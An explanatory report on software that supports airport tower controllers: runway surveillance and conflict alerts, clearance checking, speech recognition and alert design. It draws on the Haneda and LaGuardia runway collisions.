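# Software support for air traffic controllers: runway status, rescue routing and human control

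## What does a tower controller do, and where does software come in?

Tower controllers direct aircraft and vehicles on the runways and taxiways, and aircraft flying close by. They do most of this by looking out of the windows and talking on the radio. At larger airports they also have software that shows where aircraft and vehicles are on the airfield, warns when two of them are about to collide and, in newer designs, suggests what to do next. A person still gives every permission to use a runway.

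At Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines jet landed and hit a Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway, killing five of the Coast Guard crew. The tower's screens showed a warning, but no controller acted on it. At New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landed and hit a fire truck crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The tower's warning system produced no alert. These facts come from the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) and the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Neither report is final, and the Haneda investigation was still open in September 2026, according to Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026).

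### One landing and one crossing

Two tower jobs matter most here. The local controller, whom pilots address as "tower", is responsible for the runways and the airspace around the airport, and the ground controller for movement on the taxiways. Staffing ranges from one combined position to as many as ten, according to AVweb's *Who's Who In The Tower*. Haneda had twelve controllers on duty in the tower at the time of its accident, while LaGuardia had two late on a Sunday evening.

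Suppose an airliner is on its final approach and the driver of a maintenance truck wants to cross the same runway. Radar controllers at a regional facility have guided the airliner towards the airport and now hand it to the local controller, who clears it to land. A clearance is a controller's permission to land, to take off, or to enter or cross a runway. Controllers usually give it well in advance. The jet at LaGuardia was cleared to land when it was five miles out, two minutes and ten seconds before its main wheels touched down. Forty seconds after the clearance, another airplane that had just landed was still rolling along the same runway.

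The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates US aviation and employs most of the country's tower controllers. Its *Airport Traffic Control* requires the controller to make sure that the runway is free of all known vehicles, equipment and people before a landing aircraft crosses the threshold, where the landing surface begins. After the controller clears an aircraft to land, others may still be using the runway until the aircraft reaches the threshold, and the controller has to remember that clearance while talking to everyone else.

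The truck, meanwhile, has reached the hold-short line, a painted line before the runway that nobody may pass without a clearance. Its driver calls the ground controller, who must ask the local controller for permission and name the exact intersection. The local controller answers with the word "cross", the runway and the intersection. The ground controller passes the permission on and later confirms that the truck is clear, so both controllers know about the truck. A local controller can also deal with a vehicle directly, which is quicker but leaves out the ground controller. This happened at LaGuardia, where the ground controller was busy with an emergency at a terminal and the local controller was transmitting on both frequencies.

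The FAA's *Taxi and Ground Movement Procedures* requires that, when an aircraft is arriving, the truck either finish crossing before the aircraft reaches the threshold or stay behind the hold-short line until the aircraft has passed the crossing point. The truck may also cross once the aircraft has finished its landing roll and the controller knows that it will leave the runway, or stop, before that point. The controller may not tell the driver to cross behind the landing aircraft, because the driver might pick the wrong aircraft. Each runway on the route normally needs its own permission, and a vehicle must be across one runway before it gets permission for the next. US controllers say "proceed" or "hold" to a vehicle rather than "cleared", although the rulebook calls the permission a crossing clearance.

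The driver then repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. The *Manual on the Prevention of Runway Incursions* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, requires flight crews to read back every clearance to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of or cross a runway. A readback is a good way to check that the crew heard the clearance correctly, but it doesn't check whether the clearance was sound. The fire crew at LaGuardia read back its clearance when the jet was about 3,700 feet from the intersection. A readback also doesn't show the controller where anyone is. At Haneda, the Coast Guard crew understood that they had permission to enter the runway, and the tower did not know that they had entered it.

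All of this talk goes over a radio channel that only one person can use at a time. Anyone who transmits while someone else is speaking will probably jam the other listeners' receivers, as the FAA's *Radio Communications Phraseology* warns pilots, and will then have to call again. At LaGuardia, another transmission blocked the fire trucks' first call. The crew tried again 34 seconds later, and 23 seconds after that the tower asked which vehicle wanted to cross. During that minute the jet went from 3.7 to 1.5 nautical miles from the crossing point.

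Local controllers must scan the runways by eye as much as they can, and ground controllers must help them. Darkness and fog make this harder, and buildings can block the view. Software was first introduced to help with these problems.

### Four kinds of software

The most basic kind of software shows a map of the airfield, with the traffic moving on it, on a screen in the tower. ASDE-X, the surface surveillance system at 35 major US airports including LaGuardia, produces this map by combining radar with signals from transponders, which are devices that transmit a vehicle's or aircraft's identity and, in some types, its position. The FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Procedures* tell controllers to use the map to augment what they see out of the window. Controllers may also base clearances on it and use it to check that a driver has gone where he was told, and they must not let an aircraft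 land while it shows an unidentified object on the runway.

A safety net is software that warns of an imminent collision after ordinary control has failed to prevent it. The one in ASDE-X, which the FAA calls safety logic, predicts the paths of aircraft and vehicles on the runways and sets off visual and audible alerts when it projects a possible collision, according to the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014). If the alert concerns an arriving aircraft that has not yet reached the threshold, the controller must order a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. In most other cases the FAA leaves the response to the controller's judgement. Haneda's system turned the runway yellow on the screen without any sound, and the tower had no rule on how to respond. A safety net also depends on reliable tracking. The sensors at LaGuardia could not reliably follow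 the closely bunched fire trucks, so the safety logic had no truck's path to compare with the jet's.

Decision aids go further and recommend an action. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an early example, COMPAS, which went into operation at Frankfurt in 1991. It calculates each aircraft's arrival time, works out a landing order, and shows one letter beside the aircraft's label on the controller's display: X to speed it up by as much as two minutes, O to leave it alone, R to delay it by up to four minutes, or H to hold it for longer. The controller decides how to bring about the delay. The fuller version of an American counterpart, the final approach spacing tool, could suggest specific speeds and headings.

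The remaining kind is a signal that goes straight to drivers or pilots. LaGuardia is one of 20 US airports with runway status lights, red lights in the pavement that software switches on when a runway is unsafe to enter or take off from. The lights where a taxiway meets the runway turn red when an aircraft is approaching to land, without any action by a controller. Because they respond to the aircraft and not to the truck, they came on at LaGuardia even though the safety logic gave no alert. The airborne equivalent is TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that gives pilots a spoken instruction to climb or descend. TCAS affects controllers too. The National Research Council found that it had moved a little authority from the ground to the cockpit, and that pilots did not always tell the controller about the manoeuvre, even afterwards.

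A single device can be hard to classify. The fire truck at LaGuardia carried a tablet that showed the truck, other vehicles and aircraft on a map and could alert the crew when they neared a runway. It could not detect a coming collision, so it was mostly an airfield display, used in a truck rather than a tower.

### The airport surface and the wider region

Unlike the runway systems, COMPAS and the spacing tool manage the flow of traffic across a region. The planning element of the American system, which its developers at NASA called the traffic management advisor, starts calculating when an aircraft is about 200 miles or 45 minutes from its final approach. Haneda's runway monitor, by contrast, can warn of a conflict from 48 seconds before the arriving aircraft is due at the threshold.

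That difference in time affects how serious a mistake is. A poor landing order 45 minutes out usually causes delay, and several people have time to fix it, whereas an overlooked fire truck leaves only seconds to react. Flow tools also carry a safety risk, as the National Research Council anticipated. Their main purpose is to fit more aircraft into the same airspace (one trial improved traffic flow by 13 percent), and it is harder to recover in fuller airspace if the advice becomes unreliable. But experience with sequencing arrivals is weak evidence on whether software can safely choose when a truck should cross a runway.

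### What human-in-the-loop means

In a human-in-the-loop design, software informs or advises, and a person must decide before anything is done. The American flow tools met that definition because they displayed their advice on a screen and controllers still had to speak each clearance. The National Research Council believed that people are more likely to think about an instruction if they have to say it aloud than if they can send it with one keystroke.

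When a person supervises automatic action, the software acts by itself, and the person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas in a human-in-the-loop design nothing happens. The red lights that face pilots and drivers at runway entrances can work either way. Haneda has stop bars, and when they are in use, a controller turns off the relevant one while clearing an aircraft to enter the runway. (They were out of service for renewal work on the night of the accident, and the airport normally uses them only in poor visibility.) LaGuardia's runway entrance lights go on and off automatically, without a controller's decision.

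Under this definition, a person makes the decision, but they may not have the time or information to make it well. A controller who accepted every suggestion without checking it would still meet the definition. Researchers also use "human-in-the-loop" in an unrelated sense, to describe tests in which people take part, for instance by grading the software's performance.

### Two senses of rescue routing

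Rescue routing can mean getting fire trucks across the airfield. The airport's fire and rescue service (ARFF) often has to cross a runway to reach an emergency. At LaGuardia, seven vehicles were heading to an aircraft near a terminal on a route that crossed runway 4. A crossing like this involves the same hold-short line, local controller and crowded radio channel as an ordinary one, but it is more urgent and involves a convoy instead of one truck.

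Controllers may also have to find a runway for an aircraft in distress. A crew with a failed engine or smoke in the cabin needs a runway that is within reach and long enough to stop on, and other traffic has to get out of the way. The search may begin far from any tower, with regional radar controllers, and the pilot makes the final decision about where to go. Under FAA rules, for example, when a pilot is escaping from wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground, the controller must not issue instructions that contradict what the pilot is doing, but should keep passing on warnings about terrain and other traffic. Finding a runway and tracking its status are often needed together, because a crew in distress usually wants fire trucks waiting beside the runway.

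### What is in service and what is still a prototype

Surveillance pictures, safety nets and direct signals are all in daily use. Eight Japanese airports had runway occupancy monitoring by the time of the Haneda accident, including Haneda, which had used it since fiscal 2010. Japan has since strengthened the alerts to controllers at its eight major airports and plans to extend runway status lights there. Since 31 March 2026, it has also required vehicles that approach the runways to carry position transmitters. All US commercial carriers had TCAS by 1993.

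Sources disagree about how far decision aids have developed. In *Automate to illuminate*, from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic service providers, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of the Austrian provider Austro Control says that rule-based safety nets are mature. She says a few providers have decision support in early operation or in shadow trials, where software runs on live data without affecting traffic. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and that existing tools predict conflicts without suggesting what to do about them. Their first claim fits the evidence, but the second is too strong, because Frankfurt's controllers were getting one-letter suggestions in the 1990s, and the AI routing adviser that the FAA began to roll out in 2026 is also a decision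 aid.

Software that makes control decisions itself is still experimental. According to Carvell and colleagues, the closest to operational use is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that relies on hand-built rules of thumb rather than machine learning. Their own two agents, one based on rules and the other on numerical optimisation, directed simulated aircraft through a fictional block of high-altitude airspace. Instructors from the British provider NATS graded them on exercises from its course for trainee controllers. The simulation included no runways or trucks. The agents also sent their instructions directly to the simulator, so they never had to wait for a gap on the radio or catch a mistake in a readback.

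## How does software work out whether a runway is safe to use?

To warn a controller about the airliner and the maintenance truck, software first has to locate both of them and follow their movement. It then works out which runway each one is on or heading for, estimates when their paths will meet, and checks the result against a rule. A clever rule can't make up for a truck that the sensors have lost. The European standard for runway alerts, ETSI's *Advanced Surface Movement Guidance and Control System (A-SMGCS)* (2020), accordingly makes the alerting service depend on a surveillance service that has requirements of its own. (A-SMGCS is the international name for systems of the same general kind as ASDE-X.)

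### The sensors

A full system uses several kinds of sensor because each kind misses something. Surface movement radar sends out pulses from an antenna that typically rotates about once a second, and picks up the echoes. It detects anything that reflects radio waves, including a truck with no equipment on board, but an echo doesn't identify the object. Buildings can hide a vehicle from the radar, and heavy rain can produce false echoes. Some American radars are also old. The one the FAA replaced at Newark in August 2026 had been there for 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Brand-New Radar* (2026). Newark's new radar was the fifth of its type in the country, and the FAA plans replacements at 44 airports.

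Multilateration locates a transponder from the signals it sends. Several receivers around the airfield pick up the same signal at slightly different times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if receiver A gets the signal one microsecond before receiver B, the transponder is 300 metres closer to A than to B. All the points that fit lie on a curve. A third receiver gives another curve, and the transponder is where the two cross. The receivers' clocks have to agree very closely, since an error of ten billionths of a second changes the calculated difference in distance by three metres.

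With ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast), an aircraft or vehicle finds its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts that position and its identity about once a second. This needs little equipment on the ground, but the broadcast position is only as accurate as the sender's GPS. Multilateration can check it, because it locates the sender from the timing of the signal without using the position in the message.

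Approach radar covers aircraft that are miles away. Its antenna turns more slowly, about once every five seconds, and an airliner at 140 knots travels about 350 metres between turns. *Advanced Surface Movement Guidance and Control (A-SMGCS)*, from the manufacturer Saab, describes a product that combines multilateration, ADS-B, vehicle tracking and surface radar, and covers both the airfield and the approach.

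### Turning sensor reports into tracks

The sensors produce a stream of position reports, often several for the same object. Software combines these reports into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position and motion. To update a track, the software repeatedly predicts where the object should be now, looks for a new report close to that point, and uses it to correct the prediction.

A standard way of making the correction is the Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever figure is more reliable:

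new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

Here *K* is a number between 0 and 1. For a single measurement of position, it equals *P* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the square of the prediction's typical error and *R* is the square of the sensor's. Suppose the software predicts that the truck is 100 metres from the middle of the runway, with a typical error of 6 metres, and the radar measures 90 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres. Then *K* is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 92 metres. This is closer to the radar's measurement because the radar has the smaller typical error.

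The software also has to match each report to a track, which is easy if the report carries an identity. If the report is a bare radar echo, the software assigns it to the nearest plausible track, or starts a new track if there isn't one nearby. It usually treats a new track as tentative until several more echoes appear where it predicted, because the first echo may be a reflection from a building or standing water, and these tend to come and go.

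### Why vehicles that drive close together merge

This matching can fail when vehicles without transmitters drive close together. A radar beam widens with distance, and one that is 0.4 degrees wide is about 10 metres across at 1,500 metres. Two trucks side by side in the beam return a single echo if the gap between them is smaller than that. As the gap opens and closes, the radar shows one object, then two, then one again.

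The position errors are modest, but they cause large errors in the estimated speed. For example, suppose two trucks, each 10 metres long, are driving towards a runway at 10 metres a second with their centres 20 metres apart. When their echoes merge, the centre of the combined echo is halfway between them, 10 metres behind the centre of the leading truck. If the software assigns that echo to the leading truck, the truck seems to have stood still for a second. When the echoes separate, it seems to cover 20 metres in a second, twice its real speed. A Kalman filter smooths out some of these errors, but the software may also assign an echo to the wrong truck, drop a track or start a new one.

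Designers keep such low-confidence tracks out of the alerting rules because they would cause false alarms. Two trucks waiting safely at the hold-short line could seem to move onto the runway whenever their echoes separated. If a false alarm concerns an arriving aircraft, US controllers must order a go-around. But excluding these tracks means the system may not alert controllers to vehicles that its radar has detected. This happened at LaGuardia, according to an analysis that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy read out (Michigan Public, 2026).

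### The test for a conflict

Once the software has a reliable track for an object, it assigns the object to a runway. Its map gives each runway a protected area that ends at the hold-short lines, and the software checks whether the object is inside that area. For an aircraft in the air, it compares position, height and direction of flight with the approach path to each runway. This step can also go wrong. The online aviation safety reference SKYbrary's page *Advanced Surface Movement Guidance and Control System (A-SMGCS)* lists a 2022 Transport Canada safety alert about transponders that wrongly report whether an aircraft is airborne, and how this affects runway alerts. Pilots can also line up with the wrong runway, and the FAA has a separate tool for this, Approach Runway Verification, which was working at more than 260 facilities by September 2026.

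The simplest test for a conflict then looks like this:

alert if an object is past the hold-short line and *d* / *v* < *T*

The aircraft is a distance *d* from the runway threshold, its ground speed is *v*, and *T* is a preset warning time. Suppose *T* is 30 seconds, the truck is past the line, and the airliner is approaching at 140 knots (nautical miles an hour). At 1.5 nautical miles from the threshold, the airliner is 39 seconds away, so there is no alert. The alert starts at about 1.2 miles, when the airliner is 30 seconds away. With a warning time of 48 seconds, the setting at Haneda, it would start at about 1.9 miles.

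Small errors in the aircraft's track don't matter much in this calculation. If its position is wrong by 100 metres, the arrival time changes by less than a second and a half. Errors in the truck's position matter more because the test depends only on whether the truck is past the line, and an error of a few metres can change the result.

The test is also too crude for a busy runway. It would give an alert for an aircraft that has just landed and is about to turn off, but not for a truck speeding towards the line. Better software predicts when the truck will enter and leave the runway and when the aircraft will reach the crossing point, and it gives an alert if those times overlap or come too close.

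Suppose the truck is 60 metres from the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The truck is 10 metres long and drives at 10 metres a second, so it will enter the runway after 6 seconds and be clear of it after 11.5. The airliner is 900 metres from the crossing point and flying at 70 metres a second, so it will get there after 12.9 seconds, 1.4 seconds after the truck has cleared the runway. If the software requires a margin of 5 seconds, it gives an alert.

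If the false speeds from the merged echoes make the truck appear to have stopped, the software predicts that it will never enter the runway and gives no alert. If they make it appear to be moving at 20 metres a second, the software predicts that it will be clear after 5.75 seconds, more than 7 seconds before the airliner arrives, and again gives no alert. An unreliable speed can therefore hide a real conflict as well as create a false one. A plain warning that something is on the runway would be more robust because it needs only a position.

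ETSI lists quantities that a buyer should measure, including the probability of detecting a dangerous situation, the probability of a false alert, the accuracy of the predicted time to the threshold, and the delay in processing an alert. Each second of delay brings the airliner 70 metres closer. The standard makes its limit on missed alerts mandatory but only recommends its limit on false alerts. That priority is reasonable for a safety net, although controllers may stop responding to one that gives too many false alerts.

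### What a VMAT changes

A Vehicle Movement Area Transmitter (VMAT) is an ADS-B unit for airport vehicles. It broadcasts the vehicle's GPS position and call sign, usually on 978 MHz, according to the FAA's *Enhancing Surface Safety*. Each report includes the vehicle's identity, so the software can assign the report to the right track even if two trucks are almost touching. The speed estimates stay steady, and the tracks are good enough for the alerting rules. VMATs help less if only some vehicles in a convoy have them, because the tracks of the other vehicles may still merge with each other or with the track of an equipped truck.

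The FAA (2026) says that vehicles without vehicle movement area transmitters (VMATs) appear on the controller's screen as blue diamonds with no identifying information, but this is true only where a surface radar can detect them. Some airports have a cheaper system from the FAA's Surface Awareness Initiative (SAI), which relies on ADS-B. On that system, a vehicle without a VMAT doesn't appear at all, as the FAA told airport operators in *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025). A runway that looks empty on an SAI screen may therefore have a truck on it. The FAA's descriptions present SAI as a traffic display that aids controllers' awareness, and don't mention collision alerts like those of ASDE-X.

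Forty-four US airports have a full system, either ASDE-X or the similar ASSC (Airport Surface Surveillance Capability). SAI is for the airports with FAA-run towers that have neither. It was working at 100 towers on 2 September 2026, up from 50 earlier in the year, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026). The FAA planned to add another 44 by the end of 2026 and to reach 220 by the end of 2028.

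Progress with the vehicles is harder to judge. In May 2026 the FAA announced that it would spend $16.5 million, or roughly $8,700 per vehicle, to put VMATs on all of its own vehicles, about 1,900 in total, at airports that have or will get one of these systems. It had been planning the project for several months and sped it up after the LaGuardia collision. It gave no completion date, saying that the pace would depend on the supply of units.

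Most fire trucks belong to airport operators, and the FAA only encourages operators to equip their vehicles with transponders. More than 50 airports had expressed interest by May. Federal grants can pay for the units, and the FAA says it is setting aside enough money to equip all airport-owned vehicles, up to the legal limit on the federal share. Airports still object mainly to the cost. The American Association of Airport Executives cites significant expense and other practical difficulties in *FAA Announces $16.5M Investment to Equip Its Airport Ground Vehicles with Transponders* (2026), and says that airports have already committed their grant money to other safety projects.

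At the FAA's average price, equipping 50 vehicles with transponders would cost about $430,000 before any grant. An airport that can't afford that could start with vehicles that cross runways, especially fire trucks, because they travel in groups. After the LaGuardia collision, Homendy said transponders should be standard on airport vehicles (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although the NTSB had never recommended them. A Senate bill would have the FAA review vehicle operations, training and technology (Walsh, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety*).

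### Comparing clearances instead of positions

Even with perfect tracks, software that works only from positions can't distinguish a truck that will stay at the hold-short line from one that has just received permission to cross. The difference shows up only when the truck moves. The clearance is available earlier, but the software can use it only if there is a way to get it into the computer.

Eurocontrol's A-SMGCS specification (second edition, April 2020) sets out three alerting functions, which SKYbrary defines briefly. Runway Monitoring and Conflict Alerting (RMCA) is the position-based kind described above. Conflicting ATC Clearances (CATC) checks each clearance a controller enters against those already in the system and gives an alert if local rules don't allow the combination. Conformance Monitoring Alerts for Controllers (CMAC) checks whether aircraft and vehicles are following their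 clearances and the airport's procedures.

Suppose the controller clears the airliner to land and then, when it is 40 seconds from the threshold, clears the truck to cross in front of it. CATC can give an alert as soon as the controller enters the crossing clearance, before the truck has moved. RMCA, with the simple 30-second test, would not give one for at least another 10 seconds. If the truck instead crosses without clearance, CATC has no crossing clearance to compare with the landing clearance, but CMAC would give an alert as the truck passed the line. CMAC would also suit a case like that of the Coast Guard aircraft at Haneda.

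The local rules about which clearances conflict need care. The eATM Portal, the website of the European master plan for air traffic management, gives the example of one aircraft cleared to line up on a runway while another is cleared to take off. It is harder to write a rule for landing and crossing, because US controllers may let a truck cross well ahead of an aircraft that already has its landing clearance. A rule that never allowed the two clearances together would trigger an alert for many ordinary crossings. The rule would also have to account for the aircraft's arrival time, and the portal allows for rules that use surveillance data as well as the controller's entries.

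CATC and CMAC also depend on the controller entering every clearance. According to the eATM Portal, the European requirement is for controllers to enter all clearances to aircraft and vehicles digitally, for example on electronic flight strips. These replace the paper strips on which controllers note each flight's details and clearances. Controllers are most likely to miss an entry when they are busiest. If a controller tells a truck to cross but forgets to enter the clearance, CATC can't detect the conflict, and CMAC may raise an alert about a driver who is following the controller's instructions.

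American towers are some way from meeting this requirement. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted 19 towers that moved to electronic strips in the year to August 2026, and the FAA plans to have the strips at 89 airports. A simpler aid, the Runway Incursion Device, was in use at more than 56 towers by September. It lets a controller set a reminder that a runway is occupied or closed, but it doesn't check one clearance against another.

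### Can speech recognition enter the clearance?

Controllers already say every clearance aloud, so entering it by hand duplicates work. Ohneiser (2026), in *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions*, warns that requiring manual entry of every instruction would add to controllers' workload. Speech recognition software could instead turn the radio call into text and extract the call sign, the command and its details, such as the runway. The alerting rules could use this information directly, or the controller could confirm it first.

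Researchers usually measure speech recognition accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate depends heavily on the recordings. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on a training simulator for controllers, cites results for a version of OpenAI's Whisper model with extra training on air traffic speech. Its error rate was 1.19 percent on ATCOSIM, a set of recordings of controllers working in a simulator, and 16.74 percent on ATCO2, a set of recordings of real radio traffic. Without the extra training, Whisper's rate on ATCO2 was 24.03 percent. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists another adapted Whisper model with a rate of 15.08 percent. Both adapted models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

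At 15 percent, an eight-word instruction contains more than one error on average. If errors struck words independently, only about 27 percent of such instructions would come out perfectly, compared with 91 percent at the simulator rate. (Errors tend to cluster in bad transmissions, so the real share of perfect transcripts is probably higher than 27 percent.)

But the word error rate is a poor guide to whether the software has got the clearance right. Take the instruction "Truck one, cross runway two two at Delta". The error rate is one word in eight whether the software leaves out "at", which does no harm, or writes "hold" instead of "cross", which reverses the meaning.

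There is some evidence that software can work out what a pilot means from a poor transcript. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) describes a test on 250 radio calls from an airport without a control tower. One AI model transcribed the calls, and another identified the aircraft and what its pilot intended to do. The second model was highly accurate even though the transcripts had a fairly high word error rate, and giving the models information about the airport improved the results. However, the pilots were announcing their own plans, so the test did not include the clearances that an alerting system would have to interpret correctly.

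A useful test for a runway alert would count how often the software gets the whole clearance right, how often it produces none, and how often it produces a wrong one. If a clearance is missing and the software makes the gap obvious, the controller can enter it by hand. A wrong clearance is more dangerous because it could suppress a real alert. *AIRHILT* (2025) adds that word error rates don't show how recognition errors affect pilots and controllers in critical events, and that speech recognition would help most in events that are rare and depend heavily on the circumstances.

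Trials with controllers are more encouraging. Ohneiser draws on 16 sets of simulation trials in which more than 200 people, acting as controllers or pilots, used prototypes that included speech recognition, touch input and eye tracking. At best, the prototypes halved data-entry errors and made input 15 percent faster. Ohneiser considers the technology ready for operational use but acknowledges that it is still rare at controllers' desks. The trials support using speech recognition to reduce typing, with the controller checking the result. They are weaker evidence for letting it feed runway alerts unchecked, because a simulator has few of the blocked and garbled transmissions of a real tower frequency.

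Europe's next step combines both sources of information. *Alerts for reduction of collision risks on taxiways and runways*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR Joint Undertaking, calls for clearance checks across the whole area where aircraft move, more kinds of conformance alert, and a single status for each runway showing whether it is occupied or in conflict.

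## What should a runway status display show, and when should it raise an alarm?

Haneda's runway monitor detected the Coast Guard aircraft and showed a warning for 68 seconds, but nobody in the tower acted on it. As well as detecting a conflict, a system therefore has to warn controllers in a way that they notice, believe and know how to act on.

### The warning at Haneda

At 17:45:14 on 2 January 2024, the local controller for runway 34R told the Coast Guard crew that they were "number one" and should taxi to the holding point on taxiway C5. The controller meant that they would take off first after the Japan Airlines jet had landed. The first officer read the instruction back correctly. But according to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the captain remembered being told to line up on the runway and thought the tower was giving priority to their earthquake relief flight.

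The aircraft crossed the hold-short line at 17:46:13. Seven seconds later, the runway turned yellow on the controllers' screens and the labels of the two aircraft changed colour. The tower had 14 screens for such warnings, including a large monitor above the ground controller's position. The warning lasted until 17:47:28, one second after the collision.

The local controller was busy with other things. At 17:46:11, a radar controller asked over the intercom for closer spacing between arrivals. The local controller checked the surface display to see how many departures were waiting, refused the request and told a colleague. The controller may have looked at the display just before the runway turned yellow. The controller then turned to the approaching jet, noticed that an aircraft had stopped behind another one on the taxiway, and remembered a wingtip collision in a similar position six months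 earlier. The controller had five aircraft to handle, and two more on the same taxiway were heading for a different runway.

A departure coordinator saw on the radar room's own airfield display that the Coast Guard aircraft appeared to be entering the runway, and wondered whether the jet would go around. Fifteen seconds before the collision, the coordinator asked the tower over a loudspeaker what was happening to the jet. The local controller could see nothing wrong with the jet's approach and did not understand the question. Ten seconds later, the controller told the next arrival to slow down to leave room for the Coast Guard aircraft to take off.

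The system was set to warn controllers 48 seconds before the arriving aircraft was due at the threshold, but the warning began almost a minute before the jet got there. It started 67 seconds before the collision, and the jet hit the Coast Guard aircraft at most 560 metres past the threshold, about nine seconds' travel. The trade publication FlightGlobal gives the setting as "at least 48s", which would fit, but the Board describes 48 seconds as the start of the warning period. Perhaps the software predicted an earlier arrival. Either way, the tower had more than a minute, enough time to send the jet around.

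### Why the controllers did not rely on it

The local controller told investigators that the system was hard to rely on because it sometimes gave warnings when only one aircraft was using the runway and because it made no sound. The ground controller had a similar opinion. The tower coordinator, who was standing behind the local controller, would not normally have expected to act on a warning. None of the three remembered seeing this warning.

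Some of the unwanted warnings came from safety margins. Multilateration locates an aircraft's transponder antenna, but the nose crosses the line first, so the software adds the distance from antenna to nose for each type of aircraft. It also adds a margin for errors in the measured position. If that margin is 8 metres, an aircraft waiting properly with its nose 5 metres behind the line is treated as 3 metres over it, and the software gives a warning as soon as an arrival comes close enough.

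Other warnings were accurate but unnecessary. The Board acknowledges that the system could warn controllers even when two aircraft were using the same runway normally, one after the other. A warning that follows the system's rules but signals no danger that needs action is a nuisance alert, while a false alert comes from wrong data, such as a radar reflection that looks like a truck. Controllers have to deal with both, and may not be able to tell them apart until they have checked the runway.

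In 2024, Haneda's tower had no rule on how to respond to a warning, no formal training on the system and no written explanation of why it gave warnings. The Japan Transport Safety Board's second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), compares this with an accident in January 2001, when an airliner swerved to avoid another aircraft and people on board were injured. Radar controllers had a conflict alert at the time, but investigators found that there were no rules for responding to it. Nobody had told the controllers that it might fail to activate when they expected it to.

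The Board is also examining whether Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau did enough to collect controllers' opinions and improve the monitor after introducing it. It is also looking at a tower position that was meant to monitor aircraft movements but normally covered a different runway. The Board has not yet said what caused the accident, and in December 2025 it still planned to hold public hearings.

### Why most alerts are needless

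Even quite accurate software will give mostly needless alerts, because real conflicts are so rare. Haneda handled an average of 1,318 flights a day in December 2023. Suppose an airport has 1,300 movements (landings and take-offs) a day, and its software gives one needless alert per thousand movements. That makes 1.3 needless alerts a day, or about 475 a year. If one movement a year involves a real conflict and the software always detects it, there will be only one real alert among them. The alert and conflict rates are invented, and a real airport might go for years without a serious conflict.

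The share of alerts that are real is then:

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of movements that involve a real conflict, *s* is the probability that the software detects one, and *f* is the probability of a needless alert on any other movement. With *p* at 1 in 474,500, *s* at 1 and *f* at 0.001, about 0.2 percent of alerts are real, or one in 476.

Better detection matters for safety, but it hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. Reducing needless alerts raises that share, but slowly. With a tenth as many needless alerts, about 2 percent of all alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the software could give no more than one needless alert a year.

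A controller who works a fifth of the year's hours would get about 95 needless alerts a year and one real alert every five years on average, so ignoring every alert would nearly always be right. The Haneda controllers' distrust may have been reasonable given their experience, and reminding them to take warnings seriously would probably not have changed it for long.

Whether one needless alert per thousand movements is too many depends on what the controller has to do in response. If the controller only has to look at the runway for two seconds, 1.3 needless alerts a day add little work. But if each alert requires the controller to order a go-around, the same rate would cause more than one unnecessary go-around a day, and controllers would have to fit each of those aircraft back into the landing queue.

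### How much warning is enough?

Setting the alarm to start earlier gives people more time to react. Suppose the controller needs 3 seconds to notice an alarm, 5 to look and decide, and 4 to speak, and the pilots need 3 seconds to respond and another 5 to stop the descent. That adds up to 20 seconds, if the radio channel is free. An alarm that starts 15 seconds before the jet reaches the threshold would be too late for this sequence, while one that starts at 30 seconds leaves 10 seconds to spare. (The figures are again only an illustration, and an airport would have to measure its own.)

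The cost of an earlier alarm is that it catches more ordinary traffic. Haneda's radar controllers normally hand over arrivals to the tower at least 7 nautical miles apart, which is three minutes at 140 knots. Suppose the first aircraft leaves the runway 60 seconds after crossing the threshold, and a departure then takes 75 seconds to line up and take off. The runway is free again 45 seconds before the next arrival reaches the threshold. This is normal, efficient work. With a rule that gives an alert whenever anything is on the runway, the choice of warning time has these effects:

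| Warning time | Result for this normal sequence |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | No alert |
| 48 seconds | A nuisance alert lasting 3 seconds |
| 60 seconds | A nuisance alert lasting 15 seconds |

Software that predicts movements can avoid some of these alerts, but predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. If the software's estimate of a truck's speed is wrong by 1 metre a second, the truck's predicted position is wrong by 10 metres after 10 seconds and by 48 metres after 48 seconds. The second error is larger than the width of a runway 45 metres wide, so the software can't reliably predict whether the truck will still be on the runway.

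With a single alarm setting, alerting earlier gives controllers more time to react but produces more nuisance alerts. A system can instead use two levels of alarm. Nuisance alerts are tolerable for an early caution because the controller only has to check the runway. A later warning, issued when the conflict is more certain, can call for a go-around.

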